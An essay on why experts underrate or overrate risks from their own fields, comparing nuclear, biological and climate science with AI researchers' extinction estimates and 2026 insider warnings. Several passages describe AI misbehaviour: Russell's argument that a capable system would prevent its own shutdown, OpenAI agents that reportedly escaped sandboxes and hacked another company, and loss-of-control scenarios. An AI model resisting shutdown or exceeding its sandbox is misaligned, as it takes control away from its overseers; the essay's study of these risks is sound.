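Suppose 1,000 people train in a field. Of these, 800 put the chance that it causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, and 200 put it at 20%. Then 10% of the relaxed group leave for ordinary reasons, and 90% of the worried group leave because they are worried:

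| Group | At 0.1% | At 20% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who trained | 800 | 200 | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Those who stay | 720 | 20 | 0.64% | 0.1% |
| Those who leave | 80 | 180 | 13.9% | 20% |

The departures lower the mean estimate among practitioners by more than four-fifths, though nobody has changed their mind. If the people who left became safety consultants, risk specialists in a later survey would give a mean estimate 22 times as high as the practitioners' mean. A reader might attribute the gap to a difference in expertise, although it came entirely from who left.

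The example depends on an extreme rate of departure. If only 30% of the worried people left, the mean among those who stayed would still be 3.3%. The median doesn't change, because most members were never worried. Ord's remark is about the typical researcher, so departures matter to it mainly in fields where worried people start out as a majority or close to one. If a field started with 400 relaxed people and 600 worried ones, the original rates of leaving would lower the median from 20% to 0.1%.

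Some experts do leave their field because they think it is dangerous. In February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric's nuclear division. TIME's *The San Jose Three* reports that Minor had been responsible for designing many safety and control systems. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". The three later set up a consultancy on nuclear power, so they went from practitioners to risk specialists, as in the model.

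It's less clear what persuaded them. Minor cited a serious fire the year before at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which had convinced him that some safety systems were inadequate, but other engineers knew about the fire and stayed. TIME also notes that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group that taught reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards.

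The Manhattan Project fits this explanation poorly. In *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, Holdren describes Rotblat, a physicist, as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get the bomb. Rotblat left because his reason for building it had gone, not because he had estimated the probability of a disaster. The members of the Franck committee feared an arms race, but they stayed and wrote a report. A few scientists never joined, including Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission and turned down an invitation to work on the bomb.

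More of the nuclear physicists who worried about the bomb changed fields after the war. Rotblat moved into medical physics and Szilard into biology, so a 1961 survey of working nuclear physicists might have missed both. But most of those who worried most had already helped build the bomb by the time they left.

To test for selection, researchers would have to survey the same people before they enter a field, while they work in it and after they leave. If selection explains the low figures, each person's estimate should stay roughly constant while the average among practitioners falls. There appears to be no such study for any field discussed here.

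### Dangerous work stops

Whole fields can disappear from the comparison too. Imagine 20 technologies, five of which would each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people developed them freely. Governments ban three of the five, and engineers redesign a fourth until it's safe. Anyone who then surveys the remaining 17 fields will find only one with worried practitioners and conclude that such fields are very rare, even though a quarter of the original technologies were dangerous.

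Biological weapons research is the clearest real case, since a scientist trying to turn plague into a weapon must realise that his field could cause mass death. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975, so a survey of microbiologists today would probably not find anyone who admitted to such work. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme, so at least one dangerous field continued out of public view. Biologists have also restrained themselves by postponing some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and warning against mirror bacteria before anyone could make them.

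Nuclear power has shrunk, but the field still has plenty of engineers to survey. The three General Electric engineers immediately joined a campaign for tighter controls in California. *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Bridenbaugh by the advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap, credits the campaign with a law that still bars new nuclear plants in the state until there is a solution for high-level waste. Accidents had a larger effect. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl, according to *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell based on his book *Human Compatible*. Some of that decline was due to cost.

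People don't always abandon the most dangerous option. Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the main American centres of reactor research. In his 1994 autobiography, as quoted in Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography* (2022), he says that water-cooled reactors came to dominate because they were compact and simple enough for submarines, and that no competing design could then displace them. He says that in the earliest days he and his colleagues almost never compared the inherent safety of different reactor types, and assumed that engineers would make any reactor safe. Weinberg championed a rival design, so he had a reason to tell the story this way, but he had also proposed the water-cooled reactor for submarines himself. The US Army dropped its own small reactors because they were too difficult and costly to maintain.

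Experts' low risk estimates in surviving fields are about right if people have usually stopped or fixed dangerous work, and also if most fields were harmless from the start. A new technology is probably harmless if nearly all technologies are harmless by nature, but nobody should assume that it is if older ones are harmless because people removed the dangers and that work hasn't yet been done on the new one. Historians could help to tell which explanation is right by checking whether the files of abandoned programmes contain higher risk estimates than the files of programmes that continued.

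### Believing what suits you

Selection changes who answers. Motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence more leniently when it favours a welcome conclusion, changes what a person believes.

In an experiment that the psychologist Ziva Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. This difference did not appear among men, and it appeared among women only when the article described the risk as serious.

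Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) put people in a position closer to a scientist's. Participants read the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, in which the injured man wanted $100,000, and earned a bonus if they came close to guessing what a judge had awarded him. Some knew before reading the file whether they would represent the injured man or the driver he was suing, and others learned this only afterward. The two sides' guesses differed by more than $18,000 on average in the first group and by about $7,000 in the second.

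Most scientists are like the people who knew their side first, because they choose a field in their twenties because they like it and read the arguments about its dangers later, if at all. If motivated reasoning lowers own-field estimates, we should see two effects that the selection model doesn't predict: an individual's estimate should fall after she joins the field, and students who study the hazards before they specialise should end up more worried than those who study them afterwards.

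Cognitive dissonance theory suggests that someone who gave up a better salary to join a field may have a stronger need to believe that it's safe than someone who is well paid. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next person that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards the students who got $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual interpretation is that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and $20 was a good enough excuse for a lie. With only $1, it was easier to decide that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Similarly, a well-paid engineer can tell herself that she does risky work for the money, but someone who took a pay cut doesn't have that excuse.

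These experiments show which way motivated reasoning shifts people's judgments, but not how far it shifts those of experts. The guesses about the lawsuit differed by less than a fifth of the sum at stake, while the disputed estimates for the Shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. The participants were also judging matters that were new to them. Toxicologists in industry rated chemicals as less harmful than those in universities did, as motivated reasoning would predict, but people who already thought chemicals were safe may have been more willing to take jobs in industry.

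Russell thinks he has seen motivated reasoning among AI researchers. He lists arguments he has read or heard at conferences, for example that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He says perhaps the most common response is that people can always switch a dangerous machine off. He answers that a very capable system would expect this and prevent it, because it couldn't achieve its objective once it was off.

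Russell was most surprised by a major AI100 report, which said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects the cause is "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what its members see as attacks.

He may be right, but he infers the motive from the weakness of the arguments, and people also argue badly about subjects they haven't thought much about. He also reads the AI100 sentence broadly, because a writer could dismiss a "race of superhuman robots" without ruling out all human-level AI. The researchers he describes weren't typical either. Three years before his article, half of the respondents to the first ESPAI gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so even if motivated reasoning lowered AI researchers' estimates, the median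 wasn't near zero.

### What it costs to say so

Scientists can also be worried and keep it to themselves. Russell mocks the idea that anyone who raises a risk must be "against AI", and asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". Chet Holifield, the congressman who oversaw the American atomic laboratories, took roughly that view of nuclear safety. In the early 1970s he lost patience with Weinberg and told him that if he was concerned about the safety of reactors, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy". Yet Weinberg believed that nuclear energy was, on balance, safe, clean and necessary.

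Weinberg lost his post soon afterwards, though safety wasn't the only reason. In ORNL's *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), he recalls that the head of reactor development was committed to a different type of breeder reactor, and that Holifield was furious about a plan to turn Oak Ridge into an environmental laboratory. Even so, an ambitious young engineer who saw him lose his post would probably have learned to be careful about what she said.

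When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why, according to The New York Review of Books, so he agreed to give a family reason instead. In *Rotblat Account*, he remembers that some of the scientists who thought the project should have stopped kept quiet because they feared for their careers. When a worried scientist leaves and can't say why, the field has one fewer worried person, and the colleagues who remain get no new reason to worry.

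In a study of climate science, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) describe restraint as a norm among scientists and argue that it inclines them towards less surprising and less alarming conclusions. This norm could lower experts' estimates even when their jobs aren't at risk. For example, a climatologist may be embarrassed to seem excitable about warming, even though she gains no money by playing it down.

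If fear or restraint is the main cause, scientists should give higher estimates anonymously than under their own names, and higher ones after they retire. Motivated reasoning wouldn't produce such a gap, because scientists who have sincerely talked themselves out of a worry have no higher estimate to reveal. The only anonymous survey of an ordinary field that could help check this is the 2007 survey of biologists, and it had no signed version for comparison.

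### Leaving out what other people do

The low figures might also come from a narrow reading of the question. Suppose a nuclear physicist thinks there is a 0.01% chance that a laboratory accident will cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance that terrorists will cause one with a stolen weapon, and a 5% chance that governments will cause one in a war. With the same beliefs, she could give an estimate for her own field of 0.01% if she counts only the laboratory accident, or about 6% if she counts everything that people do with nuclear physics.

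This pattern fits well with what physicists said about nuclear bombs. They dismissed the idea that a bomb would ignite the air, but several expected governments to use bombs in a ruinous war. Rotblat says that most scientists on the Manhattan Project weren't troubled by moral scruples and gladly left decisions about the bomb's use to others.

Richard Feynman recalled being advised to disclaim responsibility when he was a young physicist at Los Alamos. Bethe was worrying aloud about a social problem, and the mathematician John von Neumann replied that he felt no responsibility for such things. Futility Closet (2014) quotes Feynman's summary of the lesson: "you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". Feynman said it had made him very happy, but it didn't make him optimistic. He also recalled sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the war and thinking that people building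 a bridge were crazy, because everything would soon be destroyed. So a person can disclaim responsibility for a catastrophe while fully expecting it. Someone who feels no responsibility for the result also has less need to believe that the work is safe, which removes some of the pressure that dissonance theory relies on.

Experts sometimes have a factual argument for drawing a narrow boundary around their field. Weinberg argued that there was no necessary or even likely connection between nuclear power and nuclear bombs, because a country that wanted a bomb in secret would find it technically simpler to enrich uranium or build a special reactor than to extract plutonium from a power station. He may be right. Minor drew the boundary much wider, and in his letter he included sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons among his reasons for resigning. Two experts could therefore agree on the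 chance of a reactor accident and still give very different figures for the dangers of nuclear engineering.

Weinberg also told a story that suggests he drew his own boundary too narrowly. In 1978 he asked a nuclear engineering class at Oregon State University how Muammar Qaddafi, the ruler of Libya, might get the bomb, and suggested that Qaddafi would send 20 bright students there every year. The class laughed loudly because it included 20 young Libyans. Training people is part of a field's work, even when no power station is involved.

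Researchers could test this explanation with a simple survey, asking some members of a field about accidents in its laboratories and others about any use of its results. If experts' narrow view of their responsibility lowers their estimates, the second group should give much higher ones. The 2007 survey of biologists comes closest to this test, as it had a question specifically about misuse by others but no matching one about accidents.

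### One step away

*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) complicates these explanations, most of which suggest that closeness to a technology makes people more comfortable with it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on 140 interviews with missile-guidance engineers, military officers and officials to study how people came to believe that nuclear missiles would land where they were aimed. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many judgments had gone into them and had some doubts. Doubts were lowest among people who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures, and highest among people who distrusted the whole establishment or backed a rival weapon such as the bomber.

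*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) proposes that uncertainty is generally fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, lower among people somewhat removed from that work, and higher again among those furthest from it. For example, an engineer who has tested a gyroscope remembers the awkward readings, and so is less certain about it than an officer who has seen only one number in a manual.

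Doubt about a safety figure can raise an expert's estimate of the risk a great deal when the official figure is tiny, even if the expert still doesn't expect a disaster. Suppose a manager is sure that a risk is one in a million, but the engineer who did the calculation thinks there's an even chance that she missed something that makes the risk 1 in 100. Her overall estimate is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the manager's. If the trough is real, then, surveys should find that a field's researchers give higher estimates of its risk than its managers, sponsors or regular users do.

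NASA's managers were far more confident in the Shuttle than the working engineers were, as MacKenzie's curve predicts. But the company that made the main engines was more confident in them than NASA's engineers were, which is the opposite of what the curve predicts.

Workers at the wartime uranium plant in Oak Ridge were calm because the people who understood the danger worked somewhere else. Nobody at the plant was deceiving himself or protecting his career. Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how the Army kept the staff ignorant of what they were making. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. When they told him they would handle the purified material the same way, he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and assumed the plant was safe because it would never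 hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down and makes them far more effective, so that a much smaller amount in solution could start a deadly reaction.

But the people who produce knowledge don't always see its weaknesses best. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to tell makers from users, because several groups contribute to such models. For example, a scientist who writes the part that simulates clouds may rely on a colleague's part for the ocean. That scientist is a maker of one part and a user of the other, and could trust either too much.

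## Why might AI researchers give higher figures than most other scientists?

Half of the AI researchers who answered the latest ESPAI round gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, even though they, like other scientists, have careers and a field to defend, which should push their estimates down. In September 2026, several people at leading AI companies voiced such fears publicly under their own names, so some possible explanations can be checked against what insiders say.

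### What insiders said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces his posts and his former colleagues' replies.

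Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which is research on getting AI to do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and said of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same.

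Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising very capable systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

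Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon gave no probability, and his time limit was about 2030, while Hubinger's was 2036. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% by 2030 and 12% by 2036 could agree with both. Journalists soon obscured this difference. The L.A. Times summary changed the time limit on Hubinger's figure to "this decade", and Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that he put the chance under 10%.

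Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave no new figure, but he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Axios reports that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and that he said most people could die if that happened.

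These people all chose to speak, and nobody has polled their colleagues. Marks's remark about senior employees is an impression from inside one company.

### Nobody can prove it safe

The simplest explanation for the high figures is that AI is more dangerous than most technologies. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at every task, and researchers have no accepted calculation that rules out disaster. Collider physicists could cite the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but AI researchers have no similar evidence because people have never lived alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

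AI researchers also have trouble measuring what they have already built. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the intelligence of these systems "is not directly comparable to human intelligence". He thinks a system could be dangerous if it surpassed people in enough areas, even if it remained worse in others. He also thinks it is getting harder to tell how capable the best models are. Marks says current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He describes the industry's tentative plan as building AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*.

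A researcher who can describe a way for things to go wrong, and can't rule it out, has little reason to give a probability close to zero. This is so even though the lack of a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, as the example of the dropped pencil showed.

A figure like Hubinger's might come from multiplying three guesses. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that AI reaches superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. The product is 10%. Someone who lowered the first guess to 2% and kept the other two would get 0.4%.

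The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disputes that first step in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train its underlying language model. But he thinks this is a long way from a process that keeps improving itself without people. He compares it to the attempt to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. In seventy years, chemists have produced many of the parts but never got them to sustain one another. He also doubts that a system trained by small adjustments towards a goal set by people could invent new concepts, such as those needed to get from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity.

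The comparison with the cell is a good reason not to assume that progress on the parts will soon produce the whole. The question about gradients is weaker, because evolution also worked by small adjustments towards a crude goal, and it produced people who can do physics. Pachocki, who can see OpenAI's internal results, says they have made him more confident that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. But outsiders can't check those results, and he works for a company that would benefit if he were right.

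Yann LeCun objects to a later step. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. Asked about the OpenAI agents that hacked another company, he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed leaky and "horribly designed" sandboxes (closed environments where companies test AI) and called such incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

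He may well be right about the sandboxes, but people who fear AI often worry about systems that pursue their task in ways their makers didn't want. It also isn't very reassuring that the accident was preventable, since a leading company failed to prevent it.

The L.A. Times reports the optimists' broader argument that people averted many predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, by fixing problems as they appeared. They also argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. These are good reasons to lower the estimate for dangers that develop slowly and visibly, but they are weaker when the first serious failure would leave no chance to recover.

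People outside the field also rate AI as more dangerous than other technologies, as we would expect if the danger of AI itself explained the high figures. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They still put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.38%, so the nature of the technology can explain why AI ranks first but not why so many researchers say 10%.

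### Worried people join

In other fields, worried people may leave and lower the average. In AI, worry has also been a reason to join.

Some founders of AI companies had these fears from the start. In 2011, a year after Shane Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind, an interviewer asked him how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. His answer, which is included in If Anyone Builds It's collection, was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He was talking about the first year after AI reached roughly human level. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

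A group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021. The L.A. Times reports that they left partly because of the debate over AI's dangers, and Scripps News says they argued that their approach was more responsible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the New York Times in February 2026, "I think something will go wrong with someone's AI system. Hopefully not ours." Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety.

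The arithmetic that showed how departures can lower a field's average also works in reverse. Start with the same 1,000 people, 800 of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 200 at 20%. If the worried ones are twice as likely to enter the field, it gets 400 of them for every 800 relaxed ones, and the average is:

(800 × 0.1% + 400 × 20%) / 1,200 ≈ 6.7%

| How much likelier worried people are to enter | Relaxed | Worried | Mean | Median |
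|---|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 800 | 200 | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Twice as likely | 800 | 400 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Five times as likely | 800 | 1,000 | 11.2% | 20% |

In the earlier example, where 90% of the worried people left, the mean fell to 0.64%. Two fields could therefore recruit from groups with the same mix of opinions and end up with means that differ tenfold. The median, however, stays at 0.1% unless worried people are more than four times as likely as others to enter the field.

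Selection has serious trouble explaining the ESPAI result, because the result is a median, and a few researchers who entered the field out of fear would barely change it. Few of the 2023 respondents had a special interest in AI's social impacts, and those who had hardly thought about them gave the same typical answer, so fear can't have drawn many of them into the field.

Selection better explains differences between companies. Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. The two companies build similar systems, so the technology alone can't explain the difference. Recruitment probably explains some of it, though people also pick up opinions from their colleagues.

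AI researchers who quit their jobs over safety may also stay in the field. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic to work on alignment. A survey of practitioners would still include him. When three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in 1976, no rival reactor company claimed to be the safe one. Coxon, however, says he is leaving the AI industry. If many worried researchers did the same, the average risk estimate among those who remained could fall even as AI became more dangerous.

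LeCun also attributes the fear to the kind of people who work in the laboratories. He blames the effective altruism movement and says its followers suffer from "paranoia" that leads to bad decisions. He calls Amodei "completely deluded". Forlini notes that Amodei denies being an effective altruist and that Anthropic says its employees hold a wide range of views.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, offers a similar explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He suspects that people at these companies believe in a kind of technological salvation, in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. He doesn't think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and says many computer scientists outside Silicon Valley agree. Even if they do, ESPAI's question covered all future advances in AI, so someone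 could share his view of today's approach and still answer 10%.

The fear could be justified even if LeCun and Newport are right about where it comes from. Someone who becomes a doctor because she fears an epidemic may be right about the epidemic. But if a hospital is full of doctors who joined for that reason, their opinions aren't an independent check on the fear.

### A habit of giving numbers

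People in AI ask one another at parties for their p(doom), the probability that AI will end civilisation, whereas few bridge engineers have ever given a stranger a similar estimate for bridges. If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns on the danger, says that many people in Silicon Valley trade these figures "a bit like baseball cards" and lose sight of what the numbers would mean.

The best-known figures come from its collection and from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and they don't all measure the same thing:

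| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none given |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | about 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none given |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind (2023) | about 20% | she dies from AI | before 2100 |
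| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI (2023) | 70% | "AI doom" | none given |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety (2023) | above 80% | "p(doom)" | none given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | none given |

These people aren't a representative sample of the field, since anyone compiling such a list looks for people who have given a striking number. Several of their figures are also tentative. Krakovna introduced hers with "off the top of my head". Leike accepted an interviewer's wide range of more than 10% and less than 90%. Hendrycks said that his estimate had been around 20% two years earlier. Hinton gave a personal estimate above 50% in 2024, though he usually cites 10–20%, and he told CNN that "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

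LeCun also thinks any figure is a wild guess, but he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, would prefer researchers to stop giving numbers. He argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it's an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. His point about expertise is fair, but it applies equally to LeCun's "zero concerns".

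The habit of stating estimates publicly could also raise them. Suppose a new researcher privately thinks the chance is 2%, hears two respected colleagues say 10%, and decides that they must know something. She says 10% too, and the next newcomer hears it from three people. Economists call this an information cascade. Lichtenberg uses the idea to explain the spread of Coxon's warning, and stresses that a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Because of cascades, ten researchers who all say 10% may provide much less evidence than ten independent estimates would.

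The habit of talking about p(doom) can't be the main reason for the survey results, though. The median was already 5% in 2016, when few people had that habit. Biologists didn't have it in 2007 either, yet their most common answers about bioterrorism were 5%, 10% and 50%. Scientists in many fields evidently give the same round numbers when asked for the probability of something alarming and uncertain, and AI researchers are unusual partly because they are asked repeatedly.

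### Is it advertising?

A more cynical explanation is that AI companies say their products might end the world to make them seem extraordinarily powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics have accused the companies of this for years. Hubinger's post made sceptics more suspicious because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

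The critics also accuse AI companies of wanting rules that protect them from competition. If a government required a safety audit costing $10 million, a company worth a trillion dollars could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), LeCun worries more about this kind of regulatory capture than about extinction.

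Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If so, they understate their fear in public, whereas people using it for marketing would be expected to exaggerate it.

He also gave up money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. This is reasonable but imperfect evidence that he is sincere, because he still has shares in OpenAI and could gain if talk of superhuman AI raises the value of the whole industry. But he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company.

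Hubinger's case is harder to judge because he still works at Anthropic. Telling customers and investors that the company has no plan for its central problem looks like poor advertising, but Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company, and admitting danger frankly suits that image. A sincere statement can still help the company, so a possible benefit to Anthropic doesn't settle whether Hubinger believes what he wrote.

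The critics don't agree with one another either. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and Newport thinks the companies are acting against their commercial interest. He argues that they could stop developing the most dangerous kind of agent with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He may underestimate how much customers want agents that work for days without supervision. Still, neither his account nor LeCun's fits the idea that the warnings are a clever sales pitch.

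Whether regulation would benefit the leading AI companies depends on the rules. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. This would hurt the leading companies most, since they are the closest to building it. Milder rules, such as compulsory audits, could favour them. It is therefore reasonable to suspect regulatory capture when a company lobbies for a specific law, but much less reasonable to explain a researcher's fear of extinction that way.

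The marketing explanation also doesn't fit the dates. Legg gave his figure in 2011 and Altman wrote his blog post in 2015, before either man's company had a chatbot to sell. ESPAI's respondents were also giving high figures by 2016. They were conference authors, many of them at universities, and AI Impacts publishes their answers anonymously, so they couldn't use them to promote a product. Academics do have some reason to make their subject seem important, since a field that might change the world attracts grants, but this is a weak motive for predicting extinction, because a field that was going to cure cancer would attract grants too.

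It is also hard to argue that Hinton and Bengio warn about AI in order to sell it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the risk. Bengio said that year that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, "because I'll be so much happier". Companies that sell language models have a commercial reason to call them powerful, but LeCun also has a commercial reason to call those companies deluded, because he has started a company, AMI Labs, to develop an alternative.

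Commercial interest probably affects which warnings companies repeat and when. It doesn't explain well why researchers believe them.

### Why they continue

If a nuclear engineer thought reactors had a 10% chance of killing everyone, her colleagues would expect her to resign. But most AI researchers who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe stay in the field, and they give several reasons for staying.

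One possible reason is that they expect great benefits. Most ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and a researcher may accept some risk of disaster for the sake of new medicines. But this is a better reason to build AI eventually than to build it quickly, because most of the benefits would still be available after a delay.

Insiders talk more about competition. Marks says developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against "less responsible" companies. Coxon likewise says people at Anthropic think that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

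The argument for staying in the race can be sound. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careful company stays in and 15% if it leaves everything to a careless rival. The company then makes the world safer by staying, even though it is helping to build something that could end in disaster. But if the chance would be only 5% with both companies slowing down, each is right not to stop alone, and together they create more than twice the risk they could have achieved. Stanciuc (2026) calls this a trap in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

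It also matters whether the first two numbers are right. A careful company may push its rivals to hurry, and if its presence raises the risk from 15% to 18%, it should leave. Nobody can measure this effect, and people at every company have a motive to believe they are the careful ones. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would have to later.

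Other researchers stay because they hope to have influence. Marks says he works at Anthropic to reduce the chance of extinction, and that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee the same week he warned of losing control of AI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but then published a plan for Anthropic to go on building AI.

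Coxon tried working from the inside and gave up, concluding that even earnest safety work can't make developing human-level AI responsible unless governments intervene or the whole industry slows down. The others could reply that somebody has to do the safety work until that happens. Both positions are reasonable, and choosing between them depends on how much difference one more safety researcher makes, which is very hard to know.

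AI researchers' reasons for continuing their work may help explain their high figures. A scientist who believes her work could cause a catastrophe would normally feel pressure to quit or change her mind, and either would lower the average estimate among practitioners. If she thinks someone worse would take her place, she can keep working without lowering her estimate. The Manhattan Project's physicists had a similar reason to continue while they feared a German bomb. When that fear ended, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. An enforceable agreement to slow AI down would put today's researchers in much the same position. If most of them still wanted to continue at full speed, competition would seem much less likely to be their real reason.

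## How much should an outsider infer from an insider's figure?

Hardly anyone outside AI can check whether a researcher's 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is reasonable, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust her. Many find her warning persuasive because she helps to build the technology, and they see no reason she would give it if it weren't true.

### An admission against interest

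American courts use a similar idea. They normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can admit it if the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it was true.

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. AI researchers have reasons to play down the danger of their work.
2. They report a substantial danger anyway.
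3. Someone who says a thing against her own interest is more likely to be right than someone who says a convenient one.

If all three are true, a researcher's 10% should count for more than a 10% from somebody who already disliked AI.

People whose salaries or shares depend on AI's reputation have reasons to play the danger down. But ESPAI's answers are anonymous, so a respondent can't lose her job for answering 10%, and her only remaining reason to play the danger down is a private wish to think well of her work. Other people have reasons to talk the danger up. Safety researchers have jobs because people worry about AI, and critics accuse companies of using fear as advertising, although advertising is a poor explanation for the survey answers.

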